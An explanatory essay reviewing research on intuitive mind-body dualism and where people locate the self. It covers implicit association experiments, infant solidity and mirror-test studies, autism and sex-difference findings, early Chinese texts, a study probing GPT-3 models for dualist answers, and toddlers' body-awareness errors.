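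People answer differently when asked about the "self" instead of the mind. In a 2014 study, the psychologist Stephanie Anglin asked people where in the body the mind and the self were located. Of those asked, 97 percent placed the mind in the head or brain. About a quarter placed the self in the head, about a quarter placed it in the chest, and about a quarter said it had no particular location.

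### Where people think they are

Most people can say roughly where in their body they are. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom tested this indirectly in 2012 by showing children and adults pictures of a person with an object nearby and asking when the object was closest to the person. Both groups thought it was closest when it was in front of the eyes, rather than near the torso or feet. They gave the same answer about an alien whose eyes were not in its head, which suggests that the eyes mattered more than the head.

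*The Cartesian Folk Theater* (Forstmann and Burgmer, 2021) points out that these answers don't show whether people put the self in the eyes, behind them or in front of them. Participants may also have understood "the person" as the whole body. Other researchers have asked about the self's location more directly. Limanowski and Hecht had people place crosshairs on a silhouette to mark where the self is, and they chose the brain and the heart. Seventy-two percent said that the self has a single location in the body. In interviews by Bertossa and colleagues, 83 percent of people placed "the I that perceives" at a precise point inside the head, behind the eyes. Both blind and sighted people did this.

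Most of these researchers asked for one location, so people naturally gave one. Forstmann and Burgmer instead let participants mark as many areas as they liked, of any size, on a picture of the brain. This was to test whether people believe in what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the Cartesian theatre, a place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious. Dennett thinks there is no such place. Across studies with a total of 2,057 people, participants tended to mark a single confined area at the front of the brain and leave most of the rest unmarked. They did not do this for unconscious thinking or for unrelated brain processes. They mostly relied on intuition, and knowing more about the brain made no difference to their answers.

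Participants also believed that consciousness partly happens after the brain has finished processing information. A Cartesian agent's thinking is similarly separate from its inputs, but the participants located consciousness inside the brain. Someone who thinks her consciousness happens behind her forehead can expect a blow there to damage it, whereas a Cartesian agent cannot expect a blow to damage its own reasoning.

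It is harder to say whether something with a location can be immaterial. For Descartes, the mind takes up no space, so it can't be behind the eyes in the way that a tooth is in the jaw. Yet he thought the soul connects with the body at the pineal gland, near the centre of the brain. A participant who points behind her eyes might mean that a soul looks out from there, that her brain thinks there, or only that she seems to see the world from there. Illusions can shift where people seem to see from, so this apparent location need not reflect any belief about what the self is made of.

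Location judgments are compatible with intuitive dualism, since people who believe in ghosts also believe that a ghost can be in the attic. They count against the stronger claim that people think of the mind as having no spatial properties. In the drawing task, participants gave consciousness a size as well as a location. But asking participants to mark the parts of the brain involved in consciousness presupposes that the brain is involved, so a dualist would have had little opportunity to object.

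### Sorting words at speed

Questionnaires may miss dualism if it is a habit of thought that education hides. In *Are You a Closet Dualist*, Berent and Sansiveri (2025) tried to detect it with a brief implicit association task, which measures how easily people pair two ideas. Psychologists more often use the task to study attitudes. For instance, supporters of a political party respond faster when its name appears on screen with "good".

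Participants saw a pair of labels at the top of the screen, such as "body" and "object", and one word in the centre. They pressed one key for yes if the word belonged under either label and another for no if it belonged under neither. With these labels, the correct answer was yes for "hand" and "chair" and no for "belief" and "water". After practice, each person sorted the same 16 words twice under each of the four pairings of body or mind with object or stuff, for 128 trials. The researchers recorded speed and measured accuracy by comparing correct yes answers with mistaken ones.

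The first experiment used knowledge, belief, ideas and thoughts as the mind words. Participants sorted body parts more easily when "body" appeared with "object" than with "stuff", the label for water, sand, snow and mud. For the mind words, it made no difference whether the label was "object" or "stuff". The second experiment replaced the mind words with fear, surprise, anger and happiness, and the pattern was the same.

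These results show at most that people don't think of minds as bounded objects, not that they think of minds as immaterial, because mud is as material as a chair. Berent and Sansiveri confirmed this by asking a separate group to rate the labels from 1 (highly ethereal) to 5 (highly material). "Stuff" averaged 4.19, close to 4.76 for "object". "Solid" averaged 4.33 and "airy" 1.95, so the remaining experiments used those two labels, with chair, table, stone and brick as solid words and wind, fume, smoke and steam as airy ones.

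The researchers mainly tested for an interaction, meaning that changing the second label affects body words differently from mind words. The F values in the table measure how clearly the data show this interaction. With samples of these sizes, an F value above about 4 is statistically significant.

| Experiment | People | Labels compared | Body words easier with | Mind words easier with | F, accuracy | F, speed |
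|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Object, stuff | Object | Neither | 4.97 | 10.27 |
| 2 | 32 | Object, stuff | Object | Neither | 17.82 | 3.41 |
| 3 | 32 | Solid, airy | Solid | Airy | 49.57 | 17.98 |
| 4 | 60 | Solid, airy | Solid | Airy | 123.72 | 71.24 |
| 5 | 80 | Solid, airy | Solid | Airy | 149.42 | 29.16 |

The effect is reliable, at least among the American undergraduates who made up most of the samples. It appeared in all three experiments with "solid" and "airy", and the researchers registered their plan for the fifth experiment in advance.

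In the last two experiments, participants also rated 27 statements about mind and brain, adapted from Stanovich's scale, and 19 about the afterlife. Their averages were close to the midpoint of 3 on both sets, and slightly on the physicalist side for mind and brain. Berent and Sansiveri looked separately at the 16 people in the fourth experiment and the 28 in the fifth who averaged below 3 on both sets. Both groups showed the interaction. They sorted mind words more accurately with "airy" than with "solid", but only the group in the fifth experiment was also faster.

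Berent and Sansiveri call the 16 people staunch physicalists, but the scores don't support that description. On the statements about mind and brain, the 16 averaged 2.65 and the 28 averaged 2.77. Someone who was neutral about 18 of the 27 statements and leaned one point towards physicalism on the other nine would score 2.67. Most of the 16 were probably closer to having no firm view than to being convinced that the mind is the brain. Finding the effect at full strength in people who averaged 1.5 would be stronger evidence.

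### Whether an association is a belief

A participant can do well at this task without any view about what minds are. When the labels are "mind" and "airy", the correct answer is yes for knowledge, belief, idea, opinion, wind, fume, smoke and steam, and no for four body parts, a chair, a table, a stone and a brick. She can get all sixteen right by asking whether she could take hold of the thing. The same question works for "body" and "solid", with the answers reversed. It fails for "mind" and "solid", where she has to say yes to both "belief" and "brick" and no to both "hand" and "smoke". This would explain why people were slower and made more mistakes with that pairing.

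A physicalist can use this shortcut without contradiction, because nobody can physically hold a belief. The same is true of prices and copyrights, and it would be odd to conclude that people think prices are made of an immaterial substance. The body words in these experiments all name things with a shape, while the mind words name states or contents of a mind. The contrast may therefore reflect the difference between concrete and abstract nouns as much as the difference between bodies and minds.

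The first two experiments count somewhat against this explanation. In both, a participant could have sorted "body" and "object", or "mind" and "stuff", by asking whether the thing has a definite shape. Yet "stuff" gave the mind words no advantage. Perhaps people didn't notice that shortcut, or found it hard to use when they had to answer yes to things without a shape. Or perhaps Berent and Sansiveri are right that the mind words went with "airy" because people think of minds as ethereal, and "stuff" was too material to help.

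Testing other words could settle whether the task measures dualism. If people paired "inflation" and "copyright" with "airy" as readily as they pair "belief" with it, the task would be measuring abstractness instead. Digestion and sleep would also be useful, since they involve the body but aren't solid objects. If people sorted digestion more easily with "airy", dualism would presumably not be the reason. Running the task in several languages would help too, because English speakers already talk of airy notions and solid flesh, and participants may have learned the association from such phrases.

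Even if people do think of the mind as airy, that is not Descartes's view of it, because smoke and steam take up space. An airy mind could sit behind the eyes, where many people place themselves. At death it could drift out of the body, or it could vanish when the brain stopped. Sorting "belief" with "steam" doesn't show which of these people expect, so the task leaves open whether they think the mind can separate from the body. It has even less to do with self-placement, since a person can think of her thoughts as airy and still expect alcohol to disrupt them.

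Berent and Sansiveri call the result an implicit belief, but they also compare it to what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an alief, a response that persists even though the person knows better. Their example is rubber vomit, which disgusts people who know it is rubber and don't think anyone has been ill. The comparison fits the data better than the word "belief" does.

An alief can still affect how people reason, and Berent and Sansiveri think this one does. They cite evidence that people wrongly take a psychological trait to be innate if it shows up in a brain scan, and they attribute that error to dualism. But they did not check whether the participants with the strongest associations were also the most likely to make the error. There is better evidence that stated beliefs, though a flawed measure, are related to behaviour. In earlier research by Forstmann, Burgmer and others, people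 with more dualistic views took less care of their physical health.

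## Tests of where dualist intuitions come from

Bloom traces dualism to infancy. He thinks babies use one mental system to understand objects and another to understand minds, and that the two produce conflicting interpretations of human bodies. If so, dualism should appear in every culture, and people with weaker mindreading should be less dualist. Others think people learn dualism from stories, religion and everyday talk. In that case, it should vary with what people hear, and a learner with no inborn ideas about minds should be able to acquire it from language alone.

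The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano instead explain dualist intuitions by how the brain represents itself. People have no access to their own neurons when they think, so their minds seem to them to have no physical parts. If this explains dualism, their minds should keep seeming that way whatever they are taught. More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, a child might readily believe her grandmother's ghost stories because she already found it hard to fit minds and bodies together.

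### Two systems and one body

Suppose a child watches her mother reach for a cup of coffee. In Berent and Sansiveri's description of Bloom's account, the child's system for objects treats the hand as a solid, bounded thing, like a ball, that moves only when something touches it. Her mindreading system explains the movement by her mother's desire for coffee. Nothing touched the hand, so by the rule for objects it should not have moved. The child can resolve the conflict by supposing that the desire moved the hand and that desires are not physical. On Bloom's account, this rule about touch makes people dualists, whereas Princess Elisabeth used much the same rule to argue against Descartes.

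*Do 5-month-old infants see humans as material objects?* (Kuhlmeier, Bloom and Wynn, 2004) tested whether babies apply the rules for objects to people. Its method came from *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995), which tested four-month-olds. An object slides behind one screen, and then an object appears from behind a second screen without anything crossing the gap between them. An adult would conclude that there were two objects, since one couldn't do that. Babies who saw this later looked longer at a single object than at a pair, which suggests that the single object surprised them. Babies who had seen an object cross the gap looked longer at the pair.

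The five-month-olds reacted this way to blocks but not to people. After watching a person walk behind the screens, they looked about equally long at one person and at two, whether or not anyone had crossed the gap. Kuhlmeier and colleagues concluded that babies this age do not readily see humans as material objects. However, *Do 5-month-old infants see humans as material objects?* urges caution about this null result (a finding of no difference). The babies may have exempted people from the rule, or just lost track of a complicated moving figure.

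Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2006) replied with a different test in *Five-month-old infants know humans are solid, like inanimate objects*. Babies often see people go out by one door and come in by another, but they never see a hand pass through a wall. The researchers let 34 babies touch a long green wall and a short orange one. Eighteen of the babies then watched a toy train slide along a track, pass behind a panel and stop on the far side, while the other 16 watched a human hand do the same. Once they had got used to this, the experimenter placed one of the walls behind the panel with its top edge showing. The short wall left the track clear, but the long wall blocked it, so the hand or train seemed to pass through the long wall.

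Babies who saw the hand looked at the impossible event for an average of 11.7 seconds and at the possible one for 8.5. For the train, the averages were 12.3 and 8.7. Thirteen of the 16 babies who saw the hand looked longer when it seemed to pass through the wall, so they probably expected the hand to be solid. The evidence that babies apply the rule equally to hands and trains is weaker. The study had too few babies to rule out a difference of more than 4 seconds between the effects for hands and trains, which is larger than the average effect of 3.4 seconds.

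Saxe and colleagues doubted that babies think people are solid but can vanish in one place and reappear in another, because someone who could do that could also get past a wall, and then the hand should not have surprised the babies. They thought it more likely that the babies in the earlier study assumed the walker had taken a hidden route. The earlier study also used videos of a whole person instead of a hand. This difference probably matters less, because other experiments show that babies treat a hand alone as acting for a purpose.

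Saxe and colleagues present their result as a correction to Bloom, who had claimed that babies understand people and objects in entirely different ways. But his explanation of dualism needs something like their result. If babies did not see a hand as an object, its movement would break no rule about objects, and there would be no conflict to resolve. The greater difficulty for his explanation is that babies in earlier research, which Saxe and colleagues describe, did not expect people to need a push before they moved. So the mother's hand is supposed to break a rule that babies don't apply to people. They may accept that some solid things move by themselves, without supposing that anything immaterial moves them.

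Neither experiment was about minds. Descartes was a dualist and knew that people cannot walk through walls, so a baby who knows this could still grow up to be a dualist.

Bloom's account also has trouble explaining which mental states seem least physical. The conflict is about whatever moved the hand, which might be a desire for coffee or, in a slap, anger. But in Berent's studies, people treat emotions and plans for action as more bodily than knowledge, which moves nothing by itself. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* argues that knowledge seems ethereal next to seeing because seeing seems to belong to the eyes, while knowledge has no obvious organ. This is plausible, but it adds to Bloom's account, which alone would lead us to expect desires and anger to seem at least as ethereal as knowledge.

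### Autistic people, men and women

If mindreading helps produce dualism, people who are worse at it should be less dualist. Iris Berent first tested this by comparing autistic and non-autistic people, since many psychologists think autism makes mindreading harder. Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) reports that the autistic participants were more likely to see body and mind as one. They were more willing to say a replica of someone's body would have that person's thoughts. Unlike the other participants, they did not expect thoughts to persist in an afterlife.

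Berent then compared men and women, because women on average do slightly better than men on mindreading tests. *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males* reports on 240 people, half of them men, who considered both a replica and the afterlife. A man's odds of saying that a piece of knowledge would appear in the replica were about 2.7 times a woman's. If a woman had a 40 percent chance of saying so, a man would have about a 64 percent chance. The difference for actions and emotions was smaller and could have been due to chance.

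In the afterlife task, men's odds of saying that a trait would continue were about half of women's. But the gap was about the same for knowledge as for emotions and actions, so the men may just have believed less in an afterlife. Women are more religious than men in many Western countries, which could produce this result even if both sexes understand minds the same way. Religion doesn't explain the replica result as easily.

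Berent also measured mindreading directly with 20 short stories. In one, a power cut melts the ice cream in a fridge while some girls are asleep, and the participant has to judge quickly whether the girls believe it has melted. Men were slightly less accurate than women. Berent scored each participant's dualism by how much more often they said knowledge would survive death than emotions and actions would, and how much less often they said it would appear in the replica. This score correlated with accuracy on the stories at 0.24, so differences in mindreading account for about 6 percent of the variation in dualism scores.

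Careless participants could produce some of this correlation. Someone who clicks at random will get many of the stories wrong and will say yes to knowledge and to emotions about equally often, which gives her a dualism score near zero. She would look like a poor mindreader who is not a dualist, although her answers are not evidence of either. Berent excluded people with extreme scores, but that doesn't remove someone whose score is close to zero. A test of attention or vocabulary would help to show whether mindreading itself matters.

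In a further experiment, men were more likely than women to say that psychological traits are inborn. Berent had predicted this, reasoning that dualists would find it hard to see how immaterial knowledge could be part of the body a child is born with. However, most of the women in the sample were psychology students at her university, compared with about a third of the men, so the difference may partly be between students and other people.

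The comparison with autistic people depends on the assumption that they are worse at mindreading in general, which several researchers reject. LaCroix (2023), in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, argues that experiments meant to measure theory of mind have failed, and that research on autism based on them is pseudoscience. Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson, in *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, describe a less sweeping objection called the double empathy problem, on which the difficulty lies in the relationship between two people. An autistic woman and her non-autistic manager may misread each other, while she understands an autistic friend well. If this view is right, Berent's groups may have differed in whose minds they read best, with neither group having a weaker mindreading system.

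Autistic people don't seem less inclined to see minds around them, either. *Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism* (2022) found that people with more autistic traits reported a stronger tendency to anthropomorphise, or treat animals and things as if they had human qualities. This doesn't refute Berent, because a person can readily suppose that her car has feelings and still be poor at working out what her neighbour believes. But it suggests that "weak mindreading" covers several abilities, and Bloom needs to specify which of them produces dualism.

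The afterlife results also fit Bering's theory that belief in life after death depends on theory of mind. Bering and Bloom would both expect autistic people to give fewer afterlife answers. Flusberg and Tager-Flusberg (2006) had already asked, in a commentary on Bering, whether autistic people could believe in life after death. Autistic people are also more likely to be atheists, which would have the same effect on their answers. Their answers about replicas are better evidence for Bloom, since Bering's point about imagining one's own absence doesn't apply to a copied body.

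Other factors can also affect people's answers on these tasks. *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, an exploratory study, gave the same two tasks to people who had injured themselves. Those with the most severe history leaned further towards physicalism than the comparison group, while those with a milder history leaned slightly the other way. This pattern is hard to explain with a single mechanism that makes people more or less dualist.

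Berent acknowledges in her paper that the link between mindreading and dualism does not establish causation. She goes further in Northeastern University's *Women are more likely to perceive the mind as separate*, where she calls mindreading a mechanism that women are "probably born with" and says it seems to give rise to the contrast between bodies and minds. In Nautilus' *Why do people believe in ghost stories*, she suggests that strong theory of mind may be why people believe in ghosts, although she had not asked her participants about ghosts. She is right to be cautious in the paper, because the groups she compared differ in many other ways.

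A better test would follow people whose mindreading changes. Deaf children who learn to sign late often develop mindreading late, and they improve once they can talk about what others think. If Bloom is right, their answers about replicas should become more dualist as they improve. But they begin to hear about souls at the same time, so researchers would have to compare these children with others who gained language without much talk of thoughts and beliefs.

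### Early Chinese texts

Chinese writers before 221 BCE had no exposure to Christianity and almost certainly none to Greek philosophy, so their texts are a good test of whether dualism is a Western inheritance. Many scholars had held that early Chinese thought drew no sharp line between mind and body. Edward Slingerland and Maciej Chudek (2011) tested this claim in *The Prevalence of Mind-Body Dualism in Early China* by coding a large sample of passages that contain *xin*, a word for the heart that writers also used for the place where a person thinks and feels.

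The *xin* was the only organ that the texts regularly contrasted with the body. Over the Warring States period, which ended in 221 BCE, writers linked it less with emotion and more with higher forms of thought. If dualism is an untaught tendency, it is odd that the texts took several centuries to move towards it. Slingerland and Chudek suggest that literacy was spreading quickly, and that as many more people wrote, the word's meaning drifted towards what came naturally to them.

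Esther Klein and Colin Klein objected in 2012 that much of the change came from a difference in genre. The earliest texts include many poems, which tend to be about feelings, while later texts include more philosophical argument. They also pointed out that the dates of many texts are very uncertain. These objections mainly affect the claim that there was a change over time. It would still be notable if writers throughout the period set the heart apart from the rest of the body.

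Contrasting the *xin* with the body doesn't show that the writers thought the two could separate. An English speaker can say that she put her heart into a job but that her back is killing her, without believing that her heart could leave her body. The *xin* was also a physical organ in the chest. Like Weisman's clusters of capacities, the texts are evidence that people distinguish thinking from the rest of the body, in this case without the influence of Plato or the Church.

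### What a language model picked up

Berent and Sansiveri (2024), in *Davinci the Dualist*, used two of OpenAI's language models to test whether a learner could acquire dualism from language alone. A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, without any visual experience of moving bodies. Its developers also don't build in separate systems for reasoning about objects and minds. If such a model acquires dualism, inborn knowledge is unnecessary in principle, although children may still rely on it.

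Both models are old by current standards. OpenAI released davinci, a GPT-3 model, in 2020 and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, in late 2022. It had withdrawn both by the time the study appeared.

Berent and Sansiveri asked the models whether each of 80 psychological states would show up in a man's brain scan. Half were what they called thoughts, which were cases of knowledge or belief such as distinguishing right from wrong. The other half were emotions and actions, such as anger and squatting down. GPT-3 was only slightly less likely to answer yes for thoughts than for the other states. In the version of the question that people also answered, the gap was 4 percentage points for GPT-3 and 25 for people. The later model's answers depended heavily on the wording, as the percentages of yes answers below show.

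| Who answered, and how the question described the state | Thoughts | Emotions and actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: named the state and its kind, such as "thought" | 5 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5: gave only the kind, as in "a thought" | 1 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5: gave only the kind, as in "this thought" | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5: named the state but not its kind | 68 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5: named the state, then asked about "this" | 0 | 0 |
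| 20 people: named the state, then asked about "this" | 34 | 58 |

The largest gaps appeared when the question contained the word "thought", even if it didn't mention any particular thought. So the model had mostly learned that the words "thought" and "brain scan" don't go together. It may have learned this from the many articles that correctly explain that a scanner cannot read a person's thoughts. The fourth row is better evidence of something like the human pattern. Without the word "thought", the model still answered yes less often for states such as distinguishing right from wrong than for emotions and actions, but the gap was 20 points and it usually answered yes for both groups.

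People tend to judge thoughts less likely than emotions to show up in a brain scan but more likely to continue after death. Berent and Sansiveri therefore also asked GPT-3.5 whether the same states would continue after the man died. It answered no every time, even when they told it to assume that there was an afterlife. Because it gave the same answer for thoughts and emotions, this result is no evidence of dualism, although they count it in dualism's favour that the model no longer rated thoughts below emotions.

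In Berent's earlier studies, including those of autism and sex differences, she told participants to assume that an afterlife exists. Given the same instruction, the people in the new study were 13 points more likely to say that thoughts would continue after death than that emotions and actions would. When the researchers dropped the instruction with another 20 people, the gap fell to about 3 points, and nearly all the answers were no. This agrees with what Barrett and colleagues found when they asked about the dead in six populations. It also means that the afterlife half of Berent's dualism score mostly measures how people imagine an afterlife they were told to assume.

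Berent and Sansiveri conclude that people's ideas about minds and bodies are partly learnable from experience, which puts a heavier burden of proof on those who trace dualism to inborn knowledge. They attribute the later model's stronger bias to its being a better learner. But OpenAI had also adjusted that model, unlike the earlier one, using human ratings of its answers. Those ratings may partly explain its flat denial of an afterlife and its sensitivity to the word "thought".

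The larger difficulty is that people wrote the text the model learned from. If humans are natural dualists, their books and posts will be full of dualist phrases, and a model will pick these up whatever their origin. Berent and Sansiveri acknowledge this. The model's success therefore doesn't explain why people use such phrases. The model had also read thousands of times more words than a child hears by the age of five. Its success shows that the pattern can be learned from language, but a child has far less time and data and may need some other help to learn it.

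Nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer models. The results would now be harder to interpret, because developers train models in how to talk about minds. Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* reports that AI companies widely adopt controls to stop their models claiming to be conscious. In the study it describes, researchers at Google altered a model's internal handling of ideas such as consciousness, then surveyed it on supernatural beliefs and on whether animals and machines have minds. Such a model's answer about souls might reflect what people have written, what the company wanted it to say, or both. The best subject for a new test would be a model trained only on text, ideally about as much as a child hears, with talk of ghosts and souls removed.

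### How the brain represents itself

Descartes could find no parts in his own mind. Metzinger and Graziano would say that he accurately reported how his mind seemed to him but was wrong to trust that impression.

In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger argues that the brain builds a model of the whole person, including the body, feelings and thoughts, and that the person does not experience it as a model. He calls such a model transparent because the person looks through it, as if through a clean window. Someone with toothache feels pain in a tooth and has no sense of the brain representing that tooth. In the same way, people take the self in the model to be themselves. Metzinger concludes that there is no self apart from the organism and its model.

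Transparency alone can't explain dualism, because people's models of their hands are transparent too, and hands don't seem immaterial. Something in people's model of the mind must also make the mind seem different from a hand.

Graziano's attention schema theory proposes that dualist intuitions come from how the brain models its own attention. Attention is the brain's selection of some signals for deeper processing at the expense of others. Graziano thinks the brain controls attention with a simplified model of it, much as it controls an arm with a rough model of the arm's shape and position. The model contains nothing about neurons or competing signals, since controlling attention doesn't require those details. When a woman looks at an apple, the model represents her only as having something inside her that has taken hold of the apple. If someone asks her what that something is, she can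 only draw on the model, so she describes an awareness with no physical parts.

Graziano also thinks that people use such a model to keep track of other people's attention. In a 2019 experiment by Arvid Guterstam, Graziano and others, participants saw a picture of a face looking at a paper tube and judged how far the tube could tilt before it fell over. Their answers were slightly biased, as if the gaze were pushing the tube. The bias disappeared when the face wore a blindfold, and participants said they did not believe that eyes give off any energy. The result fits the idea that people represent attention as something invisible that reaches out of the head, though it would still take up space, as an airy mind would.

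These theories are more relevant than Bloom's to the self-placement question because they concern how a person represents her own thinking. A self-model that leaves out the brain sounds like AIXI, but a person can learn what her self-model omits. A neurologist's awareness may still feel to her as if it has no parts, but she expects a stroke to impair it.

Berent's autism results don't clearly favour Bloom over Graziano. If people model their own attention and other people's in the same way, someone who builds such models differently might be both worse at mindreading and less of a dualist. Testing which states seem immaterial would be more useful, because Bloom's account singles out states that explain action, such as desires, while Graziano's singles out awareness, whether or not it leads to action.

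One experiment seems to count against Graziano here. In *Consciousness isn’t “hard”*, Berent (2024) asked 29 people about Mary, an imaginary expert on colour vision who has spent her life in a black and white room and is then shown a red rose. In one version, the rose appears too briefly for Mary to be aware of it, although her brain registers it. In the other, she sees it consciously. Participants thought the conscious experience was more likely to show up in her brain. If awareness seemed immaterial to them, adding it to the story should not have made the experience seem more physical. However, they may have reasoned that a longer look at a rose has a greater effect on the brain. They were also judging Mary's awareness rather than their own.

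Berent takes such results to show that dualism is a soft bias, which other tendencies can outweigh when a story draws attention to the body. That could well be true, but it makes the theories harder to tell apart, because supporters of each can attribute a conflicting result to the story's wording.

A more direct test would compare people's answers about themselves with their answers about others. An experimenter could describe a machine that copies bodies, then ask half the participants what their own copy would remember and the other half what a stranger's copy would remember. If dualism begins with how the brain represents itself, people should be more dualist about themselves, because they can draw on the self-model's impression as well as what they know about brains. Bloom's account gives no reason to expect this, since the conflict between the two systems arises whether the hand that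 moves is one's own or someone else's. A difference might still have other causes, such as people's reluctance to think they could be duplicated.

Metzinger's theory also predicts that people's answers will change if their self-models do. He has suggested that the idea of the soul began with out-of-body experiences, in which people seem to look down at their own bodies from above. Someone who had never heard of souls could have such an experience and conclude that she had left her body. People who report these experiences may already believe in souls, so comparing them with other people would not show whether the experiences had changed their answers. Experimenters would need to ask volunteers about minds and copied bodies before and after altering how the volunteers represent their own bodies.

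## Experiments on how people represent their own bodies

An experimenter can use two paintbrushes and a rubber hand to change, within a minute or two, how an adult represents her own body. Infants take about two years to build that representation, and their mistakes show what it still leaves out. Both findings bear on the self-placement question, which is whether people represent their own body and thinking as things that the world can alter or end. Neither depends much on people's opinions about minds, although adults still have to report what they feel.

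### Touch and mirrors

A baby who touches her own cheek feels the touch on both her hand and her cheek, but she feels someone else's touch only on her cheek. In *Differential rooting response by neonates*, Rochat and Hespos (1997) tested whether babies respond to this difference. They watched for rooting, in which a baby turns towards a touch near her mouth with her mouth open, as if to feed. Five newborns rooted more when the experimenter touched them than when they touched themselves, while eleven four-week-olds did the opposite. Rochat and Hespos concluded that babies are born able to tell the two kinds of touch apart, but five newborns is a very small sample to support that conclusion.

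Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, tried something similar with 27 babies born several weeks early, who were about a month old on average. They expected a stronger response to the experimenter's touch but found the reverse. The babies opened their mouths or put out their tongues 35.7 percent of the time when touched by their own hand, and 24.9 percent of the time when touched by the experimenter's finger. However, the babies may have been responding to the type of touch, because the experimenter slid the baby's hand along the cheek but tapped the corner of the mouth with a fingertip. The researchers also added ten babies after a borderline result with the first 19, which makes a chance finding more likely.

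Even a clear result would show little about self-placement, because a robot with pressure sensors on its hand and cheek could distinguish one signal from two without representing itself as an object among others. But self-touch does give babies a lot to learn from. In *A Naturalistic Observation of Spontaneous Touches to the Body and Environment*, DiMercurio, Connell and colleagues (2018) followed four infants weekly from the age of three weeks and recorded up to 200 touches to the body or floor in most sessions. In *Developmental origins of bodily awareness*, Bremner (2022) argues against the view that newborns already have representations of their bodies.

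The usual test for older infants uses a mirror. An experimenter secretly puts a mark on the child's face and sees whether she reaches for her own face when she looks at her reflection. In Western countries, about half of children do this by 18 months and nearly all by 24, according to Southgate (2026), in *How does the developing mind construct a self?*

Touching their own faces seems to help children learn to recognise themselves in a mirror. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* describes a study in which researchers put small vibrating discs on the faces of children aged about 14 months. The children reached up to touch the discs, first without a mirror and then in front of one. Those who did more touching passed the mark test about two months earlier than is typical. Shannon Edison found in a thesis that the amount of experience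 children had with mirrors made no difference. A child who feels her hand on her cheek while she sees a hand touch a cheek in the mirror gets evidence that the two cheeks are the same, which looking alone would not give her.

Toddlers can also revise what they expect their bodies to look like. Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter (2006), in *Mirror Self-Recognition beyond the Face*, found that toddlers who could see a sticker only in a mirror touched it about as often when it was on their legs as when it was on their faces. When the researchers first disguised the toddlers' legs, the toddlers failed to touch the sticker, but they could do so after looking at their disguised legs for 30 seconds.

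A child who ignores the mark in the mirror test may still recognise herself. In one comparison across several countries, some children well over three did not reach for the mark, and the researchers suspected that these children thought the experimenter had put it there on purpose. *The Self Course* suggests that differences between cultures may also arise because mothers in some cultures less often ask their children who is in the mirror.

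Passing the mirror test goes along with a change in what children remember. Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*, showed 18-month-olds toys and put each one in either the child's box or that of a puppet called Sven. The 37 children who did not recognise themselves in a mirror later remembered only Sven's toys. The 34 who did tended to remember their own better, though the evidence for this was weak until a second group, aged 20 to 40 months, showed good memory for their own toys. The children who passed the mirror test were no older on average than those who failed, so age does not explain the difference. Southgate takes such findings as evidence that children form a concept of themselves in their second year rather than being born with one.

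The AIXI-like woman, who can learn about her body but not about her thinking, could pass the mirror test. She would discover that raising her arm raises the arm in the mirror, much as Hutter expects an agent to discover its hardware through its camera. Passing the test shows that a child treats her face as something other people could see and mark, but not whether she thinks anything could happen to her mind.

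### Standing on the mat

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget watched his 18-month-old daughter try to pick up a rag while she was standing on it, apparently without realising that her own weight was holding it down. Moore, Mealiea and colleagues (2007), in *The development of body self-awareness*, turned this mistake into an experiment. They attached a mat to the back of a toy shopping trolley, so that a child who took hold of the handle had to stand on the mat. Then they encouraged her to push the trolley to her mother, which she could do only after stepping off the mat.

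According to *Cultural differences in self-recognition* (Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2017), significantly more 21-month-olds than 15-month-olds realised that they had to step off the mat. The two ages did equally well when a heavy object was on the mat instead of the child, so the younger children could deal with a weight on the mat but were worse at recognising that they were the weight. One 16-month-old filmed in the task worked out that the mat was causing the problem but didn't connect the problem to herself.

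This looks like a small version of the gap in a Cartesian agent's hypotheses, because the child considers every cause except herself. Most children close the gap within a few months, which a Cartesian agent could not do for its own reasoning. But the children are learning about their weight, and AIXI could also learn that its hardware was heavy.

Ross and colleagues gave the trolley and mirror tests to children aged 15 to 18 months in rural Zambia, Dundee and Istanbul. The Scottish children passed the mirror test more often than the Zambian children but did worst of the three groups on the trolley test. A Turkish child's odds of passing the trolley test were nearly six times a Scottish child's. None of the Zambian children had seen a trolley before, so familiarity can't explain their success. But nine of the 33 refused to play with it and dropped out of the comparison, and those who stayed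 may have been unusually confident.

Passing one test did not predict passing the other in this sample, although Moore and colleagues had found a moderate correlation. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle* reports that dogs pass a similar obstacle test but fail the mirror test. Knowing what one looks like is apparently a separate ability from knowing that one is in the way. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas* adds that understanding the size of one's body may be a third.

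### Getting into a toy car

In a 2004 study, Judy DeLoache, David Uttal and Karl Rosengren let 54 children aged 18 to 30 months play with an indoor slide, a chair and a toy car big enough to sit in, then replaced these objects with miniature versions. Twenty-five of the children tried at least once to use a miniature as if it were full size. Science News Explores' *Little Toys, Supersize Mistakes* reports 40 such attempts in all. One girl could not get her foot into a tiny car, so she took off her shoe and tried again.

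Psychologists call these attempts scale errors, and most children seem to make them if someone watches for long enough. In a correction to an earlier article, Ishibashi and Uehara (2022) report them in 34 of 75 children aged 15 to 35 months. In a preschool, Rosengren, Schein and Gutierrez (2010) saw 88 percent of children make them. Rosengren, Gutierrez and colleagues (2009) asked 30 parents to watch for scale errors for six months, and 29 reported at least one, with an average of 3.2 per child.

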